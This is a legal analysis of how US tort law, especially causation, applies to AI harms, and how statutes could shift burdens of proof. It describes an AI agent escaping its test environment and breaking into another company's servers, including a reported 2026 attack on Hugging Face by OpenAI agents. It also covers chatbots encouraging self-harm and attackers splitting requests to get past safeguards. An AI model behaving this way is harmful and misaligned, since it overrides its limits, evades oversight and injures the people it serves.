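# Changing tort law by statute for AI harms: causation, liability standards and the limits of reform

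## What an injured person must prove, and who can change the rules

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. A driver who causes a crash while looking at a phone also commits a tort. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or firm being sued is the defendant. A plaintiff who wins usually receives damages, which are money to compensate for the loss. The prospect of paying damages also gives people and companies a reason to be careful, and most writers on AI liability care chiefly about this deterrent effect.

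Tort law applies to artificial intelligence without any new statute. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), that duty already binds the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company that trains a model is its developer, and the firm or person that puts the model to use is its deployer. One company can be both. But courts have said little so far about what the duty requires of a developer in practice, and several rules of tort law make a suit over an AI system hard to win. State legislatures and Congress have begun to consider changing those rules by statute. Whether a given statute would help depends on which part of the claim the plaintiff has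 trouble establishing.

### The elements of a claim

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It is the default rule for risky activities. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts impose strict liability on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and are reluctant to add others.

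Products liability is a set of special rules for harm caused by defective products. Some of the rules impose strict liability and others are close to negligence, in a mix that varies by state. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. In most states, it is an open question whether an AI model counts as a product.

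A negligence claim has five elements, and the plaintiff needs all of them. (Some lawyers count four, because they treat the two causal elements as one.)

An injured person must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Courts nearly always find a duty when the harm is bodily injury or property damage. They find one much less often for emotional injury or pure economic loss, such as lost revenue where nothing was physically damaged. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the developer owed the customer no duty to prevent that kind of loss, so the customer recovers nothing from the developer and probably nothing from anyone else.

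Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of reasonable care. Courts set that standard by drawing on precedent, expert opinion and industry custom. Departing from common safety practice counts heavily against a defendant. Complying with every applicable regulation is good evidence of care, but by default it does not guarantee that the defendant will win.

To prove factual causation, the plaintiff must meet the but-for test by showing that the harm would not have happened without the careless part of the defendant's conduct. For example, a claim fails if a speeding driver hits a pedestrian who stepped out so suddenly that a driver within the limit would have hit them too. The driver was careless and the car caused the injury, but the speeding made no difference.

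A plaintiff who meets the but-for test must also prove proximate cause, which excludes liability for harms that are too remote or unforeseeable. Judges have considerable discretion in applying this requirement. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

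The last element is damage, an injury of a kind the law recognises. Compensatory damages cover costs such as medical bills and repairs, as well as pain and suffering. Courts add punitive damages, to punish and deter, only where the defendant behaved especially badly.

The plaintiff has two burdens on each element. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a judge to let the jury decide the point. A plaintiff who fails to do so loses before the jury deliberates. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, which in civil cases usually means showing that a fact is more likely than not. A jury should therefore award the whole loss if it puts the chance of causation at 51 per cent, but nothing at 49 per cent.

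A reformer can change one of these burdens without changing the other. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal for the element of breach, a plaintiff who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned would reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness, which lightens only the burden of production. A bolder version would then shift the burden of persuasion to the developer, which would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

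### Three cases

The following cases are invented, though all of them have relatives in the news or in the courts.

In Case A, an attacker uses a developer's model to write the code for a break-in at a hospital. The hospital's network goes down, the hospital pays to rebuild it, and a patient who has to wait for emergency treatment suffers lasting injury. The patient's damage is clear, but factual causation is where the claim is most likely to fail. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone whose. Even if the patient knows this, they must show that the attacker would have failed if the developer had taken more care, and the attacker might have succeeded with a rival's model or without AI.

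Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a criminal uses a carelessly released model to build a computer worm, and they find it plausible that the developer is liable. But they assume that the criminal could not have built the worm without the model, or with a model that had reasonably effective safeguards, and a real plaintiff has to prove this.

A patient who got this far would next have to prove proximate cause. Courts now tend to treat misuse by a third party as an intervening cause, which ends the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have warned publicly about misuse of their models, which should help the patient show that it was foreseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they thought such suits would be bad for society or unmanageable for judges.

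In Case B, the escaped agent, a developer runs an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) inside its own organisation, without selling or releasing it. This is known as internal deployment. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies data, leaving that company with weeks of expensive repairs. Causation is easier to prove here than in the hospital attack, because there is no human attacker in the chain and the developer's records may show what the agent did. The company's claim is weakest on duty and damage, because its loss may be purely economic. Breach is the next difficulty, since the developer will say that nobody expected the behaviour, and it holds most of the evidence about its precautions. The company can't avoid these problems by relying on products liability, because the developer sold nothing.

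Something much like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a negligence case, that reply would help OpenAI by suggesting that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it would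 also hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every lab had already identified would be hard to call unforeseeable.

The Hugging Face litigation may not settle these points, however. The first suit, filed in September, came from a public interest law group rather than the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In November, several advocacy groups sued five developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026), and California filed its own suit within days. Both November suits rely on the state's unfair competition statute, and California also alleges public nuisance. Neither suit seeks damages for negligence, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove the five elements.

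In Case C, a vulnerable user confides in a chatbot over several months, the chatbot encourages the user to self-harm, and the user is badly hurt. The complete transcript identifies the system involved, but it can't establish whether the user would have come to harm anyway. The more vulnerable the user was beforehand, the harder that is to determine. The claim is therefore again most likely to fail on factual causation, and almost as likely to fail on proximate cause, because courts have often treated self-harm as the victim's own intervening act. If the user had suffered distress but no physical injury, the claim would probably fail earlier, on duty.

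Ramakrishnan expects that when a chatbot has behaved egregiously, the plaintiff will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to get the question of breach to a jury. Gathering that evidence costs money, though, which lowers the settlement the plaintiff can get and may discourage some people from suing.

A San Francisco court has consolidated twelve suits of this type against OpenAI. In the motion for consolidation, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers described eight of the suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The families were still litigating in that court at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed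 to settle five similar cases, so no jury will decide causation in those.

### Judges and legislatures

Judges, mainly in state courts, made most of these rules one case at a time. The United States has fifty closely related bodies of tort law and no general federal one. Judges can also change the rules, but they have to wait for a suitable case, and a ruling in Ohio does not bind a court in Texas.

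Legislatures can act before anyone is hurt. They can add a new right to sue, as California did in 2025 for certain injuries from companion chatbots. They can also alter a single rule. Another 2025 California statute prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In the case of the escaped agent, the statute would remove that defense, but the plaintiff would still have to prove all five elements. Finally, legislatures can take a whole field out of tort law. Most state legislatures did this for workplace accidents in the early twentieth century, when they replaced the injured worker's lawsuit with a compensation scheme that pays regardless of fault.

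A statute can affect tort suits even if it doesn't mention damages. When a defendant has violated a law meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Any AI safety regulation could therefore change tort law as well.

Congress can do all of this for the whole country, as long as it acts under a power the Constitution gives it, such as its power over interstate commerce. It can also preempt state tort law, replacing some or all of it with federal law. The precedent that writers on AI cite most often is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up a special liability and insurance regime for civilian nuclear power.

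A legislature will not necessarily use these powers to help injured people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), courts made it substantially easier from the 1960s to recover damages for harm from defective products, but many state legislatures began limiting recovery in the 1980s.

### The 2024 exchange

In 2024, the online journal *Lawfare* published an exchange on how much AI governance should rely on tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues opened it in May, arguing that legislation could substantially ease some of tort law's limits but that others will probably persist, so tort liability should complement regulation and cannot replace it. If forced to choose, they would probably choose regulation. They still see a real role for tort law because it applies before regulation is in place, it can adapt case by case to a fast-moving technology, and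 many courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency.

Their list of limits is long, and for several items they propose a remedy outside tort law altogether.

| Limit | How it arises | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of causation | Victims may not know that AI was involved, and several firms may have had a hand in the system | Statutes on burdens of proof and on dividing damages |
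| Very large harms | Judges sometimes refuse to impose enormous liability, and a firm can pay only what it has | Regulation in advance |
| Harms to society | Election interference, for instance, may injure no particular person or property | Regulation in advance |
| Scattered harms | Many victims in many places find it hard to sue | Regulation in advance |
| Slow courts | Cases take years, and most settle without a ruling | Legislation |
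| Overconfident developers | Firms that underrate their own risks release most eagerly | Precautions compulsory for all |
| Lost innovation | Developers pay for harms but do not collect all the benefits | A mix of negligence and strict liability, still to be worked out |
| Lack of expertise | Judges and juries face technical questions, and many experts have ties to the firms | Industry standards and expert witnesses, both imperfect |

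They add that the fear of negligence suits creates a perverse incentive for a developer, which may avoid investigating or documenting its own risks in case the record later helps a plaintiff. In 2024 they thought legislatures could address this, for example by requiring firms to investigate. Ramakrishnan, writing alone in 2026, argues that no change to the liability rules themselves can adequately solve the problem.

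The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied in August that the ranking was the wrong way round. Developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, which economists call a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make them bear it. A tax is the best way to do this for climate change, because carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure but a particular flood can't be traced to a particular emitter. Weil thinks AI is closer to the reverse, since nobody can say in advance how much risk a lab's decision adds, but harm will often be traceable, if imperfectly, to a particular system and the people behind it. A regulator has to estimate the risk early, knowing less than the labs do, while a jury estimates it after a system has failed and has some evidence from the failure.

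Weil accepts that existing tort law deters very large harms too weakly, and answers most of the other side's objections by proposing changes to the law. These include strict liability, punitive damages for accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, and compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious insurer a say in an overconfident developer's decisions. Legislatures could enact almost all of these changes, and Weil would prefer that they did, because developers respond to the liability they expect and courts may take too long to create that expectation. Both sides therefore agree that legislation is needed, but they disagree about whether a reformed tort law could address catastrophic risk and whether regulators or courts are better placed to judge it.

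Weil also concedes that liability works badly if no smaller accidents come before the catastrophe, if the harm crosses borders, or if a government takes over AI development. Liability also cannot address harms with no plausible proximate cause. In Weil's example, Meta publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run it. Chinese labs learn from it and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI responds to the pressure by taking less care, and an OpenAI system then injures someone. No court would hold Meta liable, so Weil allows that publishing model weights may need direct regulation.

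## Why it is hard to prove that an AI system caused a harm

In the hospital attack (Case A) and the case of the vulnerable chatbot user (Case C), the claim is most likely to fail on factual causation. The plaintiff has to prove three things, which lawyers usually treat as a single question. The first is attribution, which means showing that an AI system was involved and whose it was. The second is the counterfactual, which means showing that the harm would not have happened without that system. The attacker might have used a different model, and the chatbot user might have come to harm anyway because of an existing illness. The third is tortious-aspect causation, which means showing that the careless part of the developer's conduct made the difference. If the developer's fault was to skip a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that running the test would have prevented this particular injury.

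A reform can make one step in the causal chain easier to prove without helping with the others. For example, if the law requires records to be kept, they may show which model an attacker used, but not whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without it.

### Attribution

The patient in Case A starts with almost no evidence. Investigators may recover the malicious code from the hospital's servers, but code that a model wrote can look the same as code that a person wrote, and the attacker has usually disappeared. The problem also arises with small crimes, such as the theft of a bank login (an example from van der Merwe and colleagues).

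The evidence available to the patient depends largely on how the attacker reached the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log each request, so a record of the attack may exist, though the patient still has to work out which company to ask for it. An open-weight model can run on the attacker's own computer, where the developer logs nothing, and Ramakrishnan expects victims to have more trouble proving which model the attacker used. Someone else may also have fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular purpose) before the attacker got it. The developer can then argue that the dangerous ability came from that further training.

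Attribution is much easier in Case C, because the user's account holds the conversations. The same is true of *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best known of the ChatGPT suits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California student, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. Nobody disputes that he used ChatGPT, but OpenAI has pleaded that he also got information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and at least one website. Even a complete transcript from one company may therefore not cover everything that influenced him.

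### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Even if the patient in Case A can prove which model wrote the code, the developer will reply that the attacker had alternatives, such as a rival's model, ready-made hacking tools or a hired accomplice. This reply gets stronger as more companies offer the same capability. If five developers carelessly release models that can write this code, each can say that the attacker would have gone to one of the other four. Courts make an exception to the but-for test when two causes, each sufficient alone, operate at the same time, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. A rival's model that the attacker never opened was not operating, so the exception probably doesn't help the patient.

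The patient has a better argument than the hospital because the but-for test concerns the particular injury. If the model only sped up the attack by a month, the hospital would have had to rebuild its network anyway. But the patient needed emergency treatment on one particular night and would not have been in the waiting room a month later. A court might still dismiss that as a coincidence of timing, and the patient would need some evidence of how long the attacker would have taken without the model.

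In cases like Case C, the counterfactual concerns the victim's own history. OpenAI made that history central to its November 2025 answer in *Raine*, arguing that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT" (NBC News, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 2025). It relied on Adam Raine's statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. He had also written that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, who ignored him (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

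A claim can succeed despite the victim's history of illness. Most injuries have several but-for causes, and a defendant must take the victim as it finds them, so a vulnerable person can recover for an injury that a sturdier person would have escaped. To win on but-for causation, OpenAI needs the jury to doubt that Adam would have lived without ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, points to conversations in which the chatbot advised Adam against telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If the jury accepts that account, the earlier years of risk could even help the family, because Adam had survived them before the chatbot discouraged him from turning to the people most likely to help.

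OpenAI also argued in its answer that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". It cited its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. This argument is partly about proximate cause and partly about shared fault. In California, shared fault reduces a plaintiff's damages without eliminating them, so OpenAI would benefit much less from a finding that the misuse caused the harm in part than from a finding that it caused all of it.

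The transcript that proves the output came from the defendant's chatbot is also the defendant's best evidence that the harm would have happened anyway, since people tell chatbots about their troubles. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family suing it had quoted selectively from the chats, and said that it had given the court the full chats under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

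No court has settled the dispute. Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed in February 2026 to coordinate *Raine* with the other ChatGPT suits, but he stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, says in its *Case Update* that it expects the coordinated proceeding to deal more efficiently with the shared allegation that the model GPT-4o is a defective product. Coordination will help less with causation, because each suit raises a separate question about what would have happened to that user without GPT-4o.

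Physical illness raises the same difficulty. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Epilepsy sometimes kills people who take their medication as prescribed, so her parents will need medical evidence that the reduced dose caused her death. In another suit, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He has to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, and that doing so would have prevented the injury.

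### Whether more care would have prevented it

A plaintiff who proves that the model caused the injury must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan describes a model that gives someone physically harmful advice after its developer carelessly skipped additional safety testing. The plaintiff must prove that the testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard.

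To prove that an extra test would have prevented the harm, a plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the flaw, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that the fix would have worked on the day. If a jury thinks each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the probability of all three is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which barely meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If each step is 75 per cent likely, the probability falls to about 42 per cent and the plaintiff recovers nothing.

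In Case A, the final step is the weakest. Attackers try to get round safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, so the developer can argue that a determined attacker would have beaten any reasonable filter. Even if the filter had held, the attacker could have used a rival's system.

*Raine* is a more concrete example. The parents allege that OpenAI, before launching GPT-4o, removed a protocol that automatically ended conversations when its monitoring system detected suicidal thoughts or plans. They also allege that the system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he worked around its guardrails. This reply helps OpenAI on breach because it suggests that the company took some care. On tortious-aspect causation, it supports both sides. It suggests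 that another such message would have made no difference, but also that the messages were too easy to get past, which is why the family says the conversations should have ended.

Some safeguards could have saved a person whom the chatbot never harmed. An alert to Adam's parents, for example, might have prevented his death even if he would have died without ever using ChatGPT. The plaintiff's claim would then be for a failure to rescue, and tort law imposes a duty to rescue much less readily than a duty not to injure.

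Weil argues that having to prove this link will make it difficult to hold developers liable for negligence at all. As Ramakrishnan reports the argument, modern models are so opaque that nobody can trace the causal path through them, so a plaintiff may be unable to show that a missing test led to a later malfunction. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause, because plaintiffs would then not have to prove that more care would have prevented it.

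### The "black box" objection

Weil's argument is a narrower version of a common complaint about negligence law and AI. Engineers can see the billions of numbers in a model but often cannot explain why it produced a given output, and critics infer that courts cannot judge whether its maker was negligent. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about highly automated vehicles, predicted that costly trials over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures" would replace familiar arguments about blame.

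Ramakrishnan considers the general complaint about opacity overblown. When someone sues a car maker for negligence, the court looks at the company's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate of the model line. In suits over careless hiring or supervision, courts consider accident rates and the quality of employee training. Courts can decide whether an employer was careless without explaining the neuroscience of a lorry driver's mistake, so Ramakrishnan argues that they should not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model either.

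This answer is convincing on breach, which concerns how the company behaved. A jury can find that a developer tested too little without knowing anything about the model's internals. The answer is less complete on causation, because the jury must still decide what more testing would have changed. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the worry about tortious-aspect causation has "somewhat greater force".

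A model is easier to investigate than a mind in one respect, because an expert can run it again. If the developer has kept the transcript and the version of the model that produced it, the expert can replay the conversation many times with and without the missing safeguard and count how often the reply changes. The expert doesn't need to know how the model works internally to do this. The results could give a jury a good idea of what the model would have written with the safeguard in place, but they could not establish what the user would have done next, or whether the developer would have delayed the launch after a bad test result. Those questions would be just as hard to answer if the model's internal workings were fully understood.

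### How judges have relaxed the proof

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that courts have faced this kind of problem before. When the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of plaintiffs with plausible claims, judges have often lowered the standard of proof or shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. Their various methods would help plaintiffs with different links in the causal chain in an AI case.

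When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts apply the *heeding presumption*, which lets the jury presume that the plaintiff would have read and followed a proper warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. Without it, the plaintiff would have to prove this, which is hardly possible when no proper warning was given. Ramakrishnan cites *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products*, a 1985 decision from the District of Columbia involving a maker of hair products. The presumption helps with tortious-aspect causation only where the missing precaution was a warning. It does not help in Case A, because no warning label would have stopped the attacker.

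A presumption that people heed warnings could matter in *Raine*, because the parents' *First Amended Complaint* includes two claims for failure to warn. OpenAI has already pleaded that Adam failed "to heed warnings", and it would use the 100 referrals to rebut any presumption that he would have heeded one more. The referrals don't show that his parents would have ignored a warning about the product's risks, because they never received one. But the family may not get the presumption at all. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow sued over the suicide of her husband, who had been taking the antidepressant Zoloft. The federal court in California refused to presume that a stronger warning would have changed anything, because it did not expect the state's courts to adopt the rule.

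*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) goes further. A naval hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. The government admitted negligence. It was hard to show that the excess caused the disease, because the drug might have done so at the proper dose and hardly anyone had ever taken so much. The appeals court upheld the award of damages. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, the court or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant must then bring evidence that it didn't.

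This rule fits tortious-aspect causation in AI cases well. Developers install self-harm safeguards because leaving them out makes self-harm more likely, so if a developer carelessly omits one and a user self-harms, the jury may infer that the omission caused the harm. The same reasoning applies to safeguards against malicious code. But the plaintiff must first establish attribution, as Zuchowicz could by showing which drug she had taken. The defendant may also rebut the inference with evidence about what would have happened without the negligence, which OpenAI says it has.

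In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. California law required the owners to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and they had done neither. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of persuasion to the owners, who had to prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths. One of its reasons was that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the owners' negligence had deprived the family of the evidence.

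A system that monitors conversations or requests for signs of danger can likewise both interrupt a harm and record it. If a developer was careless in not running one, a plaintiff could argue from *Haft* that the developer should bear the burden of proof on tortious-aspect causation. The argument might extend to attribution if the missing record would have identified the model. *Haft* binds the trial court in the ChatGPT cases. However, the plaintiffs there have extensive transcripts, so OpenAI can argue that they lack no evidence comparable to the missing witness in *Haft*.

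*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with attribution. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES using the same formula, and decades later she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her sue a group of manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

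Victims of AI misuse also often can't identify the manufacturer, but their situation differs from Sindell's in two ways. Sindell knew that her mother had taken DES, whereas the patient in Case A may not know that the attacker used AI. DES was also the same drug whoever made it, while models differ in what they can do and in how well their developers protect them. A developer with excellent safeguards could fairly object to paying in proportion to its sales. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in 2001, partly because guns, unlike DES, are not interchangeable. Models that several firms have built on the same open-weight original might be more like DES.

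Ramakrishnan thinks asbestos litigation has mattered far more in practice than DES litigation. Many workers inhaled fibres from several companies' products over decades, and no doctor could say whose fibres had caused a particular cancer. Under the ordinary but-for test, most would have had great trouble recovering from any manufacturer, and courts radically loosened the test, sometimes without openly saying so. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court kept the burden of proof on plaintiffs but required them to show only that exposure to a company's product was, to a reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in contributing to the risk of cancer.

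This approach could help with the counterfactual when several systems contributed to one harm, such as when a user confided in two chatbots or an attacker used different models to write different parts of a program. The plaintiff would not have to identify which system was decisive. However, plaintiffs in asbestos cases had decades of epidemiology linking the fibres to cancer, while research on chatbots and self-harm is much newer.

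### Why relief from a judge leaves plaintiffs uncertain

These decisions show that plaintiffs can overcome the difficulty Weil describes, but not that a particular plaintiff will. Courts developed the rules for cases about overdoses, drownings, drugs and dust, and a judge would have to choose to extend them to AI. Calabresi was applying Connecticut law in a federal court, so judges elsewhere can decline to follow his reasoning. A patient who sues over the hospital attack in one state could reach a jury on evidence that a judge in another state would consider speculation.

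Some of the flexibility is informal. Ramakrishnan explains that juries usually give a general verdict, deciding for one side without separate findings on breach and causation. A judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness can therefore easily let a weak case on causation proceed. An extreme example is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain chose not to turn back for a crew member who had fallen overboard. The man had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing, so he might well have been dead already, but the appeal court ordered full damages.

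Plaintiffs therefore get the most help on causation when they have strong evidence of breach, but that evidence is mostly in the developer's files and expensive to obtain. Ramakrishnan considers a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and the suicide of a child with an existing mental illness, which are close to Cases A and C. Without one of these relaxations, the judge in many such cases would have "little basis" for finding the evidence of causation strong enough to go to a jury.

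Most of the relaxations also ease only the burden of production, so the jury may still decide that the user would have died anyway. *Haft* and *Sindell* go further and shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant, but of these decisions they depend the most on unusual facts.

Uncertainty about whether a court will relax the proof of causation also affects cases that never reach a judge. Injured people in the United States usually pay their lawyers a share of the money they recover, so a lawyer may turn down a client whose case depends on the court relaxing that requirement. A developer deciding how much to spend on a safeguard has to predict what courts will do years earlier, before anyone has been hurt. With a statutory presumption of causation, both would know the rule in advance.

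## Statutes that presume causation or divide liability by probability

A legislature can ease the burden of proving causation in two main ways. It can enact a rebuttable presumption, under which a court treats causation as proved once the plaintiff shows certain other facts, unless the defendant disproves it. It can also drop the all-or-nothing award and make a defendant pay for part of a loss that it may not have caused. Legislatures have used both methods for older hazards such as pollution, tobacco and asbestos, and European lawmakers have drafted presumptions with AI in mind.

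Presumptions differ in how much they help a plaintiff. In American federal courts, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production. Once the defendant offers evidence that could support the opposite finding, the plaintiff still has to persuade the jury. California's Evidence Code also recognises a stronger kind, which shifts the burden of persuasion. In *Raine*, OpenAI already has evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, so the weaker kind would help his family little. If a legislature does not specify which kind it means, judges have to decide.

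### Capability to cause the harm

A person who lives near a factory and falls ill may be unable to prove that the factory's emissions were responsible. Under section 6 of the Bundestag's *Environmental Liability Act* (1990), which applies to listed types of industrial plant in Germany, that person has to show only that the plant was "inherently suited" to cause the damage. The court then presumes that it did. The plant must have been suited to cause the damage in the particular case, not just capable of causing such damage in general. The court considers what the plant released and in what concentration, the weather, the time and place, and the nature of the injury, so a neighbour who was always upwind of the chimney would probably not get the presumption.

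The presumption of causation does not apply if the operator ran the plant properly, meaning that it complied with its permits and other safety duties and nothing went wrong in operation. The court presumes compliance if the authorities prescribed checks and these revealed no violation. Under section 7, the presumption of causation also fails if something else was capable of causing the damage. The operator does not have to show that it probably did. For example, a smoker with lung disease who lives beside a smelter could lose the presumption because smoking can also cause lung disease.

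The act has a separate rule for damage that several plants were suited to cause. Under that rule too, the presumption fails only if "another circumstance" was suited to cause the damage, which suggests that an operator cannot escape the presumption merely by pointing to another operator's plant.

A legislature could write a similar rule for AI, under which a court would presume that a model caused an attack if the model could have written the code and the other evidence fitted. Five careless developers could not then defeat the claim by blaming one another. But the presumption would fail in the cases where causation is hardest to prove, because each developer could point to something else suited to cause the same damage, such as ready-made hacking tools or a skilled accomplice. The chatbot user in Case C would do worse, because an existing illness is also suited to cause self-harm.

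*Enforcement of environmental liability in the case of uncertain causality*, an economic analysis of the German act, concludes that the act's conditional presumption cannot ensure the best level of precaution when information is imperfect. One reason may be the exception for proper operation, which leaves an operator that has met the terms of its permit with little to gain from further care, even if it knows of a danger the permit does not cover.

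### Listed injuries

American vaccine law makes it much harder for the defendant to avoid paying. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes a federal programme, created in 1986, that pays for vaccine injuries regardless of fault. Court officers called special masters decide the claims, and a 75-cent tax on each dose funds the payments. A regulation, the eCFR's *Vaccine injury table*, lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptom must appear. For example, it lists anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, between 3 and 42 days after a flu vaccine.

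A claimant whose listed injury began within the required time does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The federal health department has explained that the government can defeat the claim only by showing affirmatively that something else caused the injury (HHS, 2019). The act does not let the government rely on an unknown or hypothetical cause. A claimant whose injury is not listed can still win by proving but-for causation, with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

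The table's definitions settle some disputes about other causes in advance. A brain disorder does not qualify if the evidence shows that a head injury or a psychiatric illness caused it. A shoulder injury qualifies only if the person had no earlier trouble in that shoulder that would explain the symptoms. A similar table for chatbot injuries might well exclude self-harm by users with a history of suicidal thoughts, and many likely claimants have that history.

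A table also depends on research and on officials who keep it up to date. The health secretary added shoulder injuries in 2017. In January 2021 the department published a rule to remove them, then rescinded it after the change of administration. Vaccines are easier to list than chatbots because a clinic gives a standard product at a recorded time. A chatbot's behaviour can change with an update, and a user may talk to it for months, so it is unclear when the period for the first symptom should start.

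The programme does not guarantee speed either. Claimants filed 1,301 petitions in the 2025 fiscal year and more than 3,400 were pending at year-end, but Congress allows only eight special masters. The programme also does little to deter carelessness, because claimants generally have to go through it before they can sue a manufacturer, and the tax on a dose is the same however careful its manufacturer was.

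### Statistics in place of individual proof

Tobacco companies could long answer a smoker's lung cancer claim by pointing out that people who never smoke also get the disease. That defense does not work against a claim covering a whole population, because researchers can estimate how many cases smoking adds. British Columbia's *Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2000) lets the Canadian province sue manufacturers for the cost of treating tobacco-related disease across its population, without identifying individual patients.

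The province must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the company breached a duty to people who were or might be exposed to its product, that this type of product can cause or contribute to disease, and that the company's product was on sale in the province during the breach. The court must then presume that the people exposed to the product would not have been exposed without the breach, and that the exposure caused disease, or a risk of disease, in some of them. The court works out the total cost of treatment, and each company pays its market share of that cost. A company can reduce its payment by proving that its breach did not cause the exposure or the disease.

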